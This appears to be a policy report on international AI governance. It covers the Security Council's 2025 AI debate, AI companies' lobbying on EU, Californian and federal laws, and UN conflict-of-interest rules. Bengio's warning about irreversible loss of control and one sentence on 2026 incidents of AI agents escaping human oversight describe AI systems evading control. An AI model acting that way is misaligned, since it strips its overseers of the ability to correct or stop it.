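South Korea first planned its September 2025 event as a briefing, according to Security Council Report. By the time its ambassador sent out the concept note, the event had become an open debate, the Council's first on AI. In *Letter dated 19 September 2025*, Cha (2025) asked states how they should guide AI development, which misuses were most urgent, and how the Council could help through its existing tools. He said the debate would let states exchange views and did not propose an outcome document.

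This was the first formal Council meeting on AI without a briefer from a frontier AI company. Cha did not explain the change, and his questions did not require leaving companies out. The most likely reasons are the briefers' ties to South Korea. Bengio had led the scientific report prepared for the 2024 Seoul summit, so the government knew him well. Choi grew up in South Korea and told the Council that it was deeply meaningful to speak under its presidency. South Korea may also have wanted independent advice, but none of its officials has said so on the record.

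The note listed Bengio's posts at the Université de Montréal, the Mila research institute and LawZero, a non-profit he had recently founded to develop safer AI. It listed Choi as a professor and senior fellow at Stanford, in the institute that Li co-directed. Choi was also doing research with Nvidia that year, which Cha did not mention.

### Bengio: nobody knows how to control it

The transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025) shows Bengio making a much more alarming case than either company briefer had. He said that if current trends continued, some AI systems could surpass most humans at most cognitive tasks in five to ten years. Companies were starting to use AI for AI research, he said, which could speed up progress further. He also said that scientists still did not know how to design systems that would reliably follow instructions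 and not harm people.

He described three risks. A few companies, countries or individuals could gain a decisive economic, political or military advantage. Criminals or hostile states could use AI for cyberattacks, disinformation, or chemical and biological weapons. People could lose control of AI systems, perhaps irreversibly. He asked governments to plan for this last possibility even if it was unlikely.

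Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton for work on the same technology, and their forecasts of when AI might overtake people overlap at around ten years. But LeCun assured the Council that people would stay in charge, while Bengio said that nobody yet knew how to achieve this, even for existing models. Bengio had the better case on the state of the science in 2025, since no developer could guarantee how its models would behave. Experts disagree about whether the problem is likely to prove catastrophic.

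Bengio wanted much more spending on safety research and on technology to verify that countries keep their agreements, as inspectors do for nuclear weapons. That week, he and some 200 others, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates, had called for international red lines on unacceptable uses and behaviour. He also thought governments needed "substantial visibility and control" over work companies were doing behind closed doors. He did not say whether developers should release open models.

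Yoshua Bengio had no AI product to sell, but he disclosed an interest when he told the Council about his nonprofit, LawZero, and said the world needed many more such projects. LawZero depends on donors, who give more when they are worried. Bengio also chaired the International AI Safety Report, a review by more than 100 experts under a mandate from 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. This gave him an unusual advantage as a briefer, because members could compare what he said with a published assessment that recorded disagreements. He presented some of his stronger statements, including the one about irreversible loss of control, as his own belief.

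Bengio was independent of the AI companies, but he still made a mistake. He told the Council that OpenAI had just found hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots make with confidence, to be unavoidable with current designs. OpenAI's researchers had in fact written that hallucinations were not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer when it is unsure. They blamed training and tests that reward guessing. The company was more optimistic than its critic reported, and a Council member could have checked this by reading the paper.

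### Choi: smaller models and more builders

Choi said that developers had mostly pursued a single route to progress, building ever larger models with more data and computing power. This had produced impressive results, but only a handful of companies in a few countries could afford it. She thought the concentration was bad for science as well as unfair, because researchers elsewhere could not try out other ideas.

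She wanted AI that does more with less. She said children get common sense by observing the world, not by reading endless text. LeCun had made nearly the same criticism nine months earlier, when he said that AI could not learn skills as quickly as people or even animals. Her agreement, as a university scientist, is some further evidence that he wasn't just repeating Meta's line.

Choi stressed the harm of exclusion. Leading models work less well in many languages other than English and reflect narrow cultural assumptions, and she did not think developers could fix this by patching finished models. She did not discuss weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Her requests resembled Li's: public money for risky research, shared computing, and fellowships and training across borders. She asked for open datasets in many languages but did not address whether companies should publish their most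 powerful models. Cheaper and smaller models would hardly help Nvidia, though publicly funded computing centres would probably buy its chips.

### What governments took from it

So many states wanted to speak that the Council had to resume the debate twice, even though South Korea had asked for statements of no more than three minutes. The summary in the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’* suggests that Choi's subject appealed to more states. Algeria's foreign minister said that Africa had 18 per cent of the world's people but 1 per cent of its data storage and processing capacity. Somalia's president warned of digital colonialism. Sierra Leone's foreign minister wanted global rules to limit the harm from "a few countries and private companies" holding such power. These governments had made similar complaints before, so the briefers probably reinforced their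 views more than they gave them new ideas.

The United States, which now had a different president, responded bluntly to Bengio's warning. Its representative rejected all efforts by international bodies to "assert centralized control" over AI, and called fixations on "so-called 'existential risks'" a danger to progress. This was far from the position Blinken took in December, when he told the Council that governments should set rules of the road for AI. The American position was now closer to LeCun's view of the dangers than to Bengio's, though the change of administration explains the shift far better than either briefing does.

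Other leaders took the danger more seriously. President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea, who chaired the meeting, repeated Hinton's comparison of AI to a tiger cub that might grow up to devour its owner. Poland's president thought the Council could lead in writing rules for AI in armed conflict. A binding text had little chance, because Russia had said in December that the Council was the wrong place for the subject and the United States also opposed international control.

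The closest thing to a formal outcome was a joint statement that four of the Council's fifteen members issued on 31 December 2025. Slovenia's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security* (2025) lists Denmark, France, Greece and Slovenia, all members of the European Union. South Korea, whose Council term ended that day, did not sign, although it had called the debate.

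Slovenia started the initiative as its two-year term ended, according to *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* from the Stimson Center, an American think tank. The four said that irresponsible use of AI carried significant risks and that its use must comply with international law, including humanitarian and human rights law. They described AI as an enabler of cyber and information threats, and promised to keep its implications for the Council's work under review. The Stimson Center observed that they took no position on how to govern AI, and attributed the careful wording to divisions over whether the Council should have any role.

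The four members' statement did not bind the other eleven and placed no duty on any company. Its practical value lay mostly in who had signed it, since Denmark, France and Greece would all still be on the Council in September 2026, when France took over the presidency.

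## What companies told governments in public and sought in lobbying

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all said that governments should regulate AI in some form, and since 2022 each has tried to shape particular laws. This lobbying is a good test of their public advice because a law, unlike a Council briefing, can lead to fines or keep a company's product off the market.

A company can sincerely call for regulation and still oppose a particular bill because it thinks the bill is badly written or that the wrong legislature is writing it. The companies have usually defended themselves this way. The defence is weaker when a company opposes a duty it had proposed or promised to accept, or when it offers no binding alternative.

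| Law or proposal | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, 2022–25 | Wanted general-purpose models kept out of the "high-risk" class; signed the later code of practice | Signed the code | Wanted duties to fall on firms that apply a model; signed the code | Refused to sign the code | In force since August 2024, with separate duties for general-purpose models |
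| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Opposed it; wanted federal rules | Sought amendments, then said benefits "likely outweigh" costs | Objected | Objected | Vetoed |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Wanted EU or federal arrangements to count as compliance | Endorsed it | Trade groups it supports lobbied against it | Lobbied against it, then welcomed it | Law |
| Ban on state AI laws, 2025 | Wanted relief from state rules | Opposed the ban | Reportedly lobbied for it | Reportedly lobbied for it | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
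| Frontier AI bills, 2026 | Backed parts of the first FRONTIER Act | Circulated its own draft | At odds with Anthropic over audits in Massachusetts | Signed a voluntary pact | No federal law by 4 December |

### What OpenAI wanted from the EU

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. Legislators had to decide whether a general-purpose model, which people can use for almost anything, should count as high-risk from the start. For *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Perrigo (2023) used freedom of information requests to learn what OpenAI had told EU officials.

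Three OpenAI employees met European Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022. In September the company sent a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself. It asked legislators to drop an amendment covering systems whose text or images could pass for human work. It also wanted exemptions in education and employment, so that drafting a job description or an exam question for a person to check would not count as high-risk. It wanted permission to update a system for safety reasons without waiting for a long official assessment.

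The European Parliament's text of June 2023 left out the amendment and the earlier suggestion that general-purpose systems were inherently high-risk. It also exempted systems that only assist human decisions. Negotiations continued until December, although Perrigo called this text final. The final Act still doesn't treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default, but it requires developers of the most capable ones to assess severe risks and report serious incidents. OpenAI therefore avoided the default high-risk duties but became subject to others that arguably suit a model developer better.

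The documents prove what OpenAI asked for, but not that its requests changed the law, because Google and Microsoft also wanted the burden to fall on companies that apply a model to a high-risk use. Perrigo also slightly overstates the contrast between public calls for regulation and private lobbying. OpenAI wrote its paper eight months before Altman proposed to the US Senate a licensing agency that would have covered only models above some level of capability. Altman could have believed in licensing and still thought GPT-3 harmless.

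OpenAI's behaviour in May 2023 is harder to defend. The same month he testified to the Senate, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, though he soon withdrew the warning. OpenAI told Perrigo that it had commented at policymakers' request and supported the EU's goal of safe AI. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now objected that the company boasted about its safety measures but refused to let legislators make them a legal minimum. The paper partly supports him, since OpenAI described its safeguards at length and then suggested they were a reason not to classify its systems as high-risk.

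In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act's duties on general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The refusal was consistent with LeCun's request to the Council seven months earlier for rules that did not hinder open models.

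### California's first bill

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write and follow a safety protocol, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them over catastrophic harm.

In its letter opposing the bill, OpenAI (2024) argued that the federal government should handle dangers such as biological and nuclear weapons because they are matters of national security, and that states would compete with it for scarce experts. OpenAI also said that a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation, though it accepted a role for states in issues such as deepfakes and bias in hiring. Wiener replied that OpenAI did not criticise a single provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow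 innovation* (2024). He exaggerated slightly, because OpenAI objected to enforcement by California's attorney general and to a new state board, but it made no case against the testing or the safety protocols themselves.

The letter names three federal bills that OpenAI supported. One would have given the US AI Safety Institute, which wrote voluntary standards, a basis in law. The others would have funded shared computing and AI education. None would have required developers to do anything. In the letter, OpenAI opposed the binding bill without backing a binding federal one, fifteen months after Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency. It is a reasonable inference, but still an inference, that OpenAI preferred federal law because Congress was unlikely to pass any.

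Anthropic tried to change the bill. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40* lists amendments sought that summer, which match Anthropic's requests: no penalties before a model caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety, no new state division for frontier models, no duty on cloud companies to identify large customers, and no mention of criminal penalties. An affiliate of the Center co-sponsored the bill. Legislators accepted many of the changes. Anthropic (2024) then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and its own version, and that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs, though it was not certain.

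Anthropic therefore weakened the bill and then came closer to supporting it than the other three companies did. It could argue that legislators shouldn't set detailed duties while the science of testing was immature, much as Clark had told the Council. But its amendments removed most of the state's power to act before anyone was hurt, which is strange if catastrophe was its main worry.

Clark had treated the immature science and missing standards as a reason for governments to act, but Meta treated them as a reason not to impose a duty yet. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, complained that the bill would create "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*.

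Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had called AI too important not to regulate, but the company also objected to California's AI bill. According to Local News Matters, Google said the bill would make the state one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI, and more than 130 start-up founders signed a letter warning that its vague language could "kill California tech". The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reported that the long letters from Meta, Microsoft and Google said little about the bill's protections for whistleblowers. Google declined to comment on them.

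Trade groups went further than the companies did under their own names. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) called mass-casualty harms from AI "theoretical". Google and Meta, both members of NetChoice, had signed the Seoul commitments on severe risks three months earlier. It's possible that neither company approved the wording. Members can benefit from a trade group's argument without having to defend it, so the inconsistency between the two companies' commitments and their lobbying is inferred.

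Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that the bill regulated models based on their cost and size, and could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous.

### The second bill

Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, required much less. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. The bill created no new liability for catastrophes, and legislators removed a requirement for outside audits shortly before passing it.

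Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025. In August OpenAI had written to Newsom asking California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code or a testing agreement with the federal government. TechCrunch reported that OpenAI and Meta lobbied against the bill. Two trade groups that Google supports, the Consumer Technology Association and Chamber of Progress, also lobbied against it. After Newsom signed it on 29 September, OpenAI said it was pleased that the law left a path to harmonised federal rules, and Meta called it a positive step.

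Resistance to SB 53 is clearer evidence of a gap between companies' public statements and their lobbying than resistance to SB 1047. All four companies had promised at Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and SB 53 largely made that promise a legal requirement. OpenAI replied that it wanted one set of rules instead of several, but this is less convincing because the arrangements it offered as substitutes were voluntary.

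### Overriding the states

A federal law can pre-empt, or override, state laws. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. The bill contained no federal safety rules to replace them.

OpenAI asked the White House in March for relief from state AI bills, in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Google's submission also favoured federal pre-emption of state laws. The Financial Times reported in June that lobbyists for Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft were urging senators to keep a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Amodei opposed the ban in a New York Times essay, saying ten years was far too long for a technology changing so fast. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it.

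Altman, meanwhile, changed his position openly. In May 2023 he proposed to a Senate panel that the government license powerful AI systems. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before companies could release such systems would be "disastrous". He may sincerely have changed his mind, perhaps because of competition with China. But a government that had followed his 2023 advice would have been building a licensing agency he no longer supported.

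### The frontier bills of 2026

The politics had changed by September 2026, after a summer of incidents in which AI agents escaped human oversight. OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory rules, including independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluation before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). A few days later, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, backed parts of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would require outside audits of the largest developers. The company had never before supported a federal mandate for third-party assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

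This was a real move, and it came eight days before Altman briefed the Council. OpenAI also stood to gain from the original FRONTIER Act, which would have overridden state laws on frontier AI, as the company had wanted since 2024. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that OpenAI was the company most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee.

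Anthropic's conduct went the other way. In July Anthropic (2026) wrote that governments should be able to verify companies' safety claims and "ultimately have a way to slow or block" dangerous models. It called its proposals the strongest from any frontier lab or policymaker. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compared it with the FRONTIER Act and found it much weaker:

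- To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or to independent evaluators.
- The court would have to weigh the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. The draft did not tell it to weigh the harm of leaving the model on the market.
- Evaluators could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them or define what counts as a safe model.
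- The bill would override California's SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed a year earlier, along with similar laws in New York and Illinois. It would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

Hashim credited the draft for its provisions on companies' security, failures of containment and the automation of AI research. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, told critics that the pre-emption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

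Anthropic did not literally contradict its July statement, because petitioning a court is "a way to block" a model. Nor had it opposed every kind of pre-emption. Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) described the advocacy group Anthropic was funding as against overriding state laws "without a strong federal standard". Whether the draft fits that position depends on whether its standard is strong, and a standard that no regulator can update would probably not stay strong for long. The public draft documents the gap in substance between what Anthropic said and what it sought, but the motive is inferred. Hashim thought Anthropic was protecting itself from an administration that had already targeted it, which is a different worry from lost sales but biases its advice in the same direction.

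The companies also differ at state level. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* covers a Massachusetts proposal to make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months. Anthropic's split from its rivals suggests that it was more willing to accept frequent audits than its federal draft alone implies. OpenAI, which supported audits in Congress, could again say that it objected to having fifty different state versions.

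Meta preferred voluntary commitments to legislation. *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026) reports that in September Zuckerberg and other technology executives signed President Trump's "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", a voluntary pact that left companies to police themselves. Two weeks earlier, in a letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition of campaign groups had asked senators to have the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards and to leave states free to go further.

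Three bills on frontier AI were before Congress on 4 December 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, described a revised FRONTIER Act with no binding federal safety standards and a MONITOR Act that would require approval before release. The third, a draft SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside companies and could limit how fast capabilities grow. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. A company that wants a single set of national rules would therefore have to accept binding federal rules and still follow the state ones. Hashim and colleagues reported no company's position on the new texts, two of which had appeared that week. Support for them would be better evidence of sincerity than support for the original FRONTIER Act, because OpenAI and Anthropic could no longer expect relief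 from state law in return.

### Money in elections

Companies and their executives also spent heavily on the US midterm elections of November 2026. Most of the money went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

The biggest AI super PAC network, Leading the Future, supports light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among the largest donors. The named donors are OpenAI's president and investors rather than the company itself, though press reports sometimes describe the network as backed by OpenAI. The donations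 are therefore evidence of what those donors want and only suggest what the company wants.

A rival network, Public First, favours stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's associated non-profit, Public First Action, in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. The company says that neither donation may be used to influence an election. This restriction is probably less meaningful than it sounds, because a group that receives $40 million for public education can spend more of its other money on campaigns. Amodei personally gave $1 million to the super PAC network, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). In April Anthropic also set up a conventional PAC for donations to candidates. Employees would fund it through voluntary contributions of up to $5,000 each a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied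 Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

Meta put $65 million into four super PACs of its own and later took back $25 million. A spokesperson called the refunds "adjustments". Brockman reportedly cancelled a further $25 million for Leading the Future. Google does not appear among the main donors to either network, though both it and Meta contributed to Trump's White House ballroom.

The most expensive fight was a Democratic congressional primary in New York, where Alex Bores, who had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law, was a candidate. By Stan's figures, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, while Sledge put the total at $21.3 million. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and was not an opponent of regulation.

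AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 congressional seats. Shortly before the vote, Sledge calculated that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future's largest expenditure on such a race was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. In October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

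Anthropic has now paid $40 million to promote regulation of its own industry, and few companies do that just for appearances. OpenAI asked for mandatory rules in September 2026, but its president has supported a network that spent millions to stop a co-author of New York's rules from reaching Congress. Both positions are consistent with preferring national law to state law, but they are harder to reconcile on how strict the law should be.

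### What researchers have measured

It is harder to establish whether any of this amounts to regulatory capture. A researcher has to show that a rule serves the public worse than it otherwise would have, that the industry caused the change, and that it intended to. The evidence on AI mostly covers the industry's efforts, and much less of it covers their effects.

Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy. The experts worried mainly that regulatory capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that put too much weight on some goals over others. Asked how companies exert influence, they mentioned agenda-setting in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10 and information management in 9. Seven mentioned status, because officials tend to defer to prestigious people,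 and seven mentioned influence over the media.

A Council briefing offers a company at least three of these channels, since it helps set the agenda, lets the speaker choose what information to share, and confers status. But the figures show only the number of interviews in which a channel came up, not how often companies used it or whether it worked. The seventeen interviewees may also share assumptions, and they spoke before most of the election spending and the federal bills of 2026.

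*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) is a thematic analysis of transcripts from the US Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings in 2023 and 2024, which opened with Altman's first testimony. Thematic analysis looks for recurring ideas in a text. It can reveal assumptions that senators and witnesses share, but not who persuaded whom or what lobbyists told the same senators in private.

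Lobbying spending figures have different weaknesses. In October 2025 the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl added up entries in the EU's lobbying register and found that the digital industry was spending €151 million a year, up from €113 million in 2023. Companies estimate these sums themselves, and the totals cover every digital subject, from advertising to copyright. US disclosures also combine many subjects. Meta reported spending about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic about $3 million each, but much of Meta's lobbying concerned child safety and competition law. Spending totals also don't show which positions a company supported or opposed.

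Comparing consultation responses with the rules that follow gives better evidence of influence. Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, studied almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 US federal rules, none of them about AI. Agencies tended to change their final rules in the direction that business commenters wanted, but did not do the same for other commenters. This comparison still can't rule out that businesses had better arguments. On AI, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examines the related question of how public comments bring evidence to regulators.

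Legal scholars have mostly argued from the structure of the industry. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to regulatory capture because it changes quickly, a few firms hold most of the resources, and policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to those firms for it. By contrast, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that shut out competitors, and that a central AI regulator would face pressure from many other groups whose work AI threatens, such as lawyers, teachers and doctors.

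The fights over these laws mostly support that counter-argument. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047 alongside the start-ups, although they would have had reason to back it if they had seen it as a way to raise their rivals' costs. SB 53 could hardly have protected Anthropic from small competitors either, because its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Companies most often sought weaker rules, later rules, or federal rules that did not yet exist, which is closer to what Wei's experts feared.

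## Conflict-of-interest rules at the UN, from tobacco to AI

International organisations had to decide how to treat advice from companies with a stake in the outcome long before AI companies began to offer it. A conflict of interest is a financial or other stake that could bias a person's advice. A person can have one and still give honest advice, so the rules mostly cover who may take part, what they must declare and who reads the declarations. UN bodies differ widely on all three.

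| Body or forum | May people from the industry take part? | Who checks their interests? | Can the public see the declarations? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WHO tobacco convention | Only as far as regulation requires | Each government | Depends on the country |
| WHO, under its 2016 framework | Yes, except tobacco and arms companies | WHO staff, overseen by its Executive Board | A register describes each organisation |
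| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Yes, unless the conflict is serious | A standing committee and senior scientists | No |
| UN climate conferences | Yes | Nobody systematically | Affiliations, if participants give them |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Yes | The UN Secretary-General | None published |
| Security Council briefings | Yes | No rule found | No declarations |

### Shutting out the tobacco industry

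The strictest of these rules comes from the tobacco control treaty of the World Health Organization (WHO), which took effect in 2005 and has 183 parties. Article 5.3 obliges them to protect their public health policies from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". The parties adopted guidelines in 2008 that start from a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the industry's interests and public health policy. They tell governments to:

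- deal with tobacco companies "only when and to the extent strictly necessary" to regulate them, and in public where possible;
- keep the companies' employees off advisory committees and out of delegations to treaty meetings;
- refuse partnerships and non-binding agreements with the industry;
- make companies report their production, revenues, lobbying and political donations.

The guidelines are this strict because of the tobacco companies' past conduct. In 1998, American lawsuits forced the companies to release millions of pages of internal documents. A committee of experts working for WHO read many of these and reported in 2000 that the companies had tried for years to undermine the organisation, often through scientists and institutes that hid their funding. A rule that only asked advisers to declare their interests would have relied on disclosure by people who were already hiding them.

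Governments police their own compliance with Article 5.3 and report to the treaty's secretariat, which cannot punish them. The parties have applied the rule most strictly to their own meetings. In 2014 they refused to let Interpol attend as an observer, after the cigarette maker Philip Morris International had pledged Interpol €15 million. But China owns the world's largest cigarette company, and its delegations have included officials from the state tobacco monopoly.

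Anti-tobacco campaigners score governments on how well they resist the industry, and in their 2023 index of 90 countries, more scores had worsened than improved. The share of the world's adults who smoke has fallen from about a third in 2000 to about a fifth. Taxes, advertising bans and smoke-free laws probably explain most of the decline, and nobody has isolated the effect of Article 5.3. Its defenders can argue that governments would have passed fewer of those laws if the industry had taken part in the discussions, which is plausible but hard to test.

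Article 10 of the treaty requires governments to make manufacturers disclose to the authorities what their products contain and emit. Companies must therefore supply data even though they have no part in making policy.

### WHO's rules for everyone else

Most industries are harder to shut out of health policy than tobacco. WHO needs drug companies to make vaccines and food companies to change recipes. Its 2016 Framework of Engagement with Non-State Actors covers companies, charities, foundations and universities. Under the framework, WHO "does not engage with the tobacco industry" or with arms makers, and its staff should take particular care with other businesses whose products harm health.

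Before WHO works with an organisation, a central unit checks who owns and funds it and what it might gain. WHO may then go ahead, set conditions or refuse. It publishes a register of the organisations it deals with, and its Executive Board, made up of member states' nominees, oversees the framework. A 2019 evaluation found that staff applied the framework unevenly and that some thought the checks were slow enough to discourage useful cooperation.

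WHO has separate rules for individual experts, who fill in a declaration of interests before they advise it. Staff judge whether an interest is relevant and large enough to matter. They can let the expert take part fully, keep her out of some discussions or exclude her entirely.

Before the swine flu pandemic of 2009, WHO collected such declarations from scientists who helped write its guidance on pandemic flu, but did not publish them with the guidance. In June 2010 the *British Medical Journal* reported that some of these scientists had done paid work for Roche and GlaxoSmithKline, which made the antiviral drugs that governments then stockpiled. An independent review in 2011 found no evidence of wrongdoing, but criticised the lack of open procedures for handling conflicts among advisers. By then the suspicion had damaged WHO, which could have published the declarations at the start with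 little trouble.

### Climate: oil company authors and conference badges

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, had no conflict-of-interest policy for its first two decades. It adopted one in 2011, after an outside review of its procedures. The policy covers current interests that could "significantly impair the individual's objectivity" or give someone an unfair advantage. A strong opinion doesn't count as a conflict if its holder has nothing to gain from it, and the IPCC deals with opinions by balancing the views on its author teams. Its definition of a conflict is narrower than the economists' idea of bias, which need not involve personal gain.

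Authors declare their interests on a form before they are appointed and update it every year. Senior scientists in each working group review the authors' forms, and a standing committee reviews the leadership's. The forms stay confidential.

The policy has not kept oil company employees out. An ExxonMobil scientist and a Saudi Aramco economist helped write the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, and campaign groups protested. The report still concluded that the world had to cut net carbon dioxide emissions to zero by about 2050, which the industry was unlikely to welcome. The two were among about 90 authors, so they had little chance of steering the report. Outside reviewers also sent in more than 42,000 comments, which the IPCC published with the authors' replies. Readers had no access to the authors' declarations, but they could see who had objected to a sentence and what the authors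 did about it.

Critics of the IPCC have worried about conflicts of interest involving environmental campaigners as well as industry. In 2011, before its new conflict-of-interest policy was operating, the IPCC published a report on renewable energy that gave prominence to a scenario in which renewables met 77 per cent of the world's energy needs by 2050. A Greenpeace campaigner had helped to produce the scenario and was also a lead author on the chapter that assessed it.

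At the annual UN climate conferences, governments negotiate and others watch, lobby and hold side events. Companies cannot register as observers, so their staff attend with trade associations or on government badges. Since the 2023 conference in Dubai, the UN climate secretariat has asked everyone who registers to state their affiliation and their relationship to whoever nominated them, and it publishes the answers. Participants can choose not to disclose the relationship, and the secretariat does not systematically check what they write.

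Even so, the change gave outsiders much more information. The campaign coalition Kick Big Polluters Out counted 636 fossil fuel lobbyists at the 2022 conference and 2,456 in Dubai. Some of the increase came from the conference's growth and some from lobbyists being identifiable for the first time, so the two figures don't measure a fourfold rise in lobbying. Disclosure still has large gaps. Transparency International found that more than half the people in national delegations at the 2025 conference in Brazil had withheld their affiliation or given a vague one.

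It is hard to tell whether disclosure has changed any decisions. The Dubai climate conference had a record number of lobbyists and an oil company's chief executive as its president, but it was also the first to call for a transition away from fossil fuels. The lobbyists may have weakened the wording, but a list of their names isn't enough to establish whether they did.

### How the UN chose its AI panel

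Governments followed the IPCC's example when they set up the UN scientific panel on AI, which the High-level Advisory Body had recommended. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), adopted by consensus that August, gives the panel 40 members who serve for three years "in their personal capacity". They review existing research and publish a yearly summary that may inform policy but not prescribe it. The mandate excludes military uses of AI, so the Security Council can't ask the panel for advice on autonomous weapons.

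Candidates must give "full disclosure of all conflicts of interest", including financial, professional and personal ones, when nominated and throughout their service. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* records that negotiators made disclosure a requirement only in the third revision, which also barred UN employees. The final text does not specify who should read the declarations or whether to publish them, but it calls for donations to the panel to be "made public in the interest of full transparency".

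In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, attributes the vagueness to disagreement among governments. Developing countries wanted a modest channel for governments to guide the panel, while richer countries opposed any such channel. Nearly everyone agreed on protecting the panel from big technology companies, but governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a loose text. At the IPCC, a plenary of all member governments sets the conflict-of-interest policy, whereas the AI panel's own chairs have to write its procedures.

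The Assembly did prevent governments from changing the wording of the panel's reports. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had suggested an advisory council that could amend a report by a two-thirds majority. The resolution contains no such provision, and the United Nations' *FAQ* states that the panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval.

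Anyone could apply to join. The position was unpaid, according to the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* (2025), so it was easier to accept for people whose employers would allow them the time. More than 2,600 people applied. According to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, three UN bodies reviewed the applicants, and he then recommended 40 people.

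The General Assembly approved the whole list of nominees to the AI panel on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The United States argued that the UN should not be assessing AI. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), an account from the UN's information centre for Western Europe, reports only one complaint about a conflict of interest. Ukraine, which abstained, objected to the Russian nominee's links to a state-owned bank. The UK urged the panel to agree on and publish procedures for weighing evidence and handling disagreements.

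### Who on the panel works for a company

The United Nations' *Panel Members* has a short biography of each member. Eight of the 40 give a current post at a company or an active role as its founder:

- Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft
- Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind
- Maximilian Nickel of Meta
- Silvio Savarese, chief scientist of Salesforce
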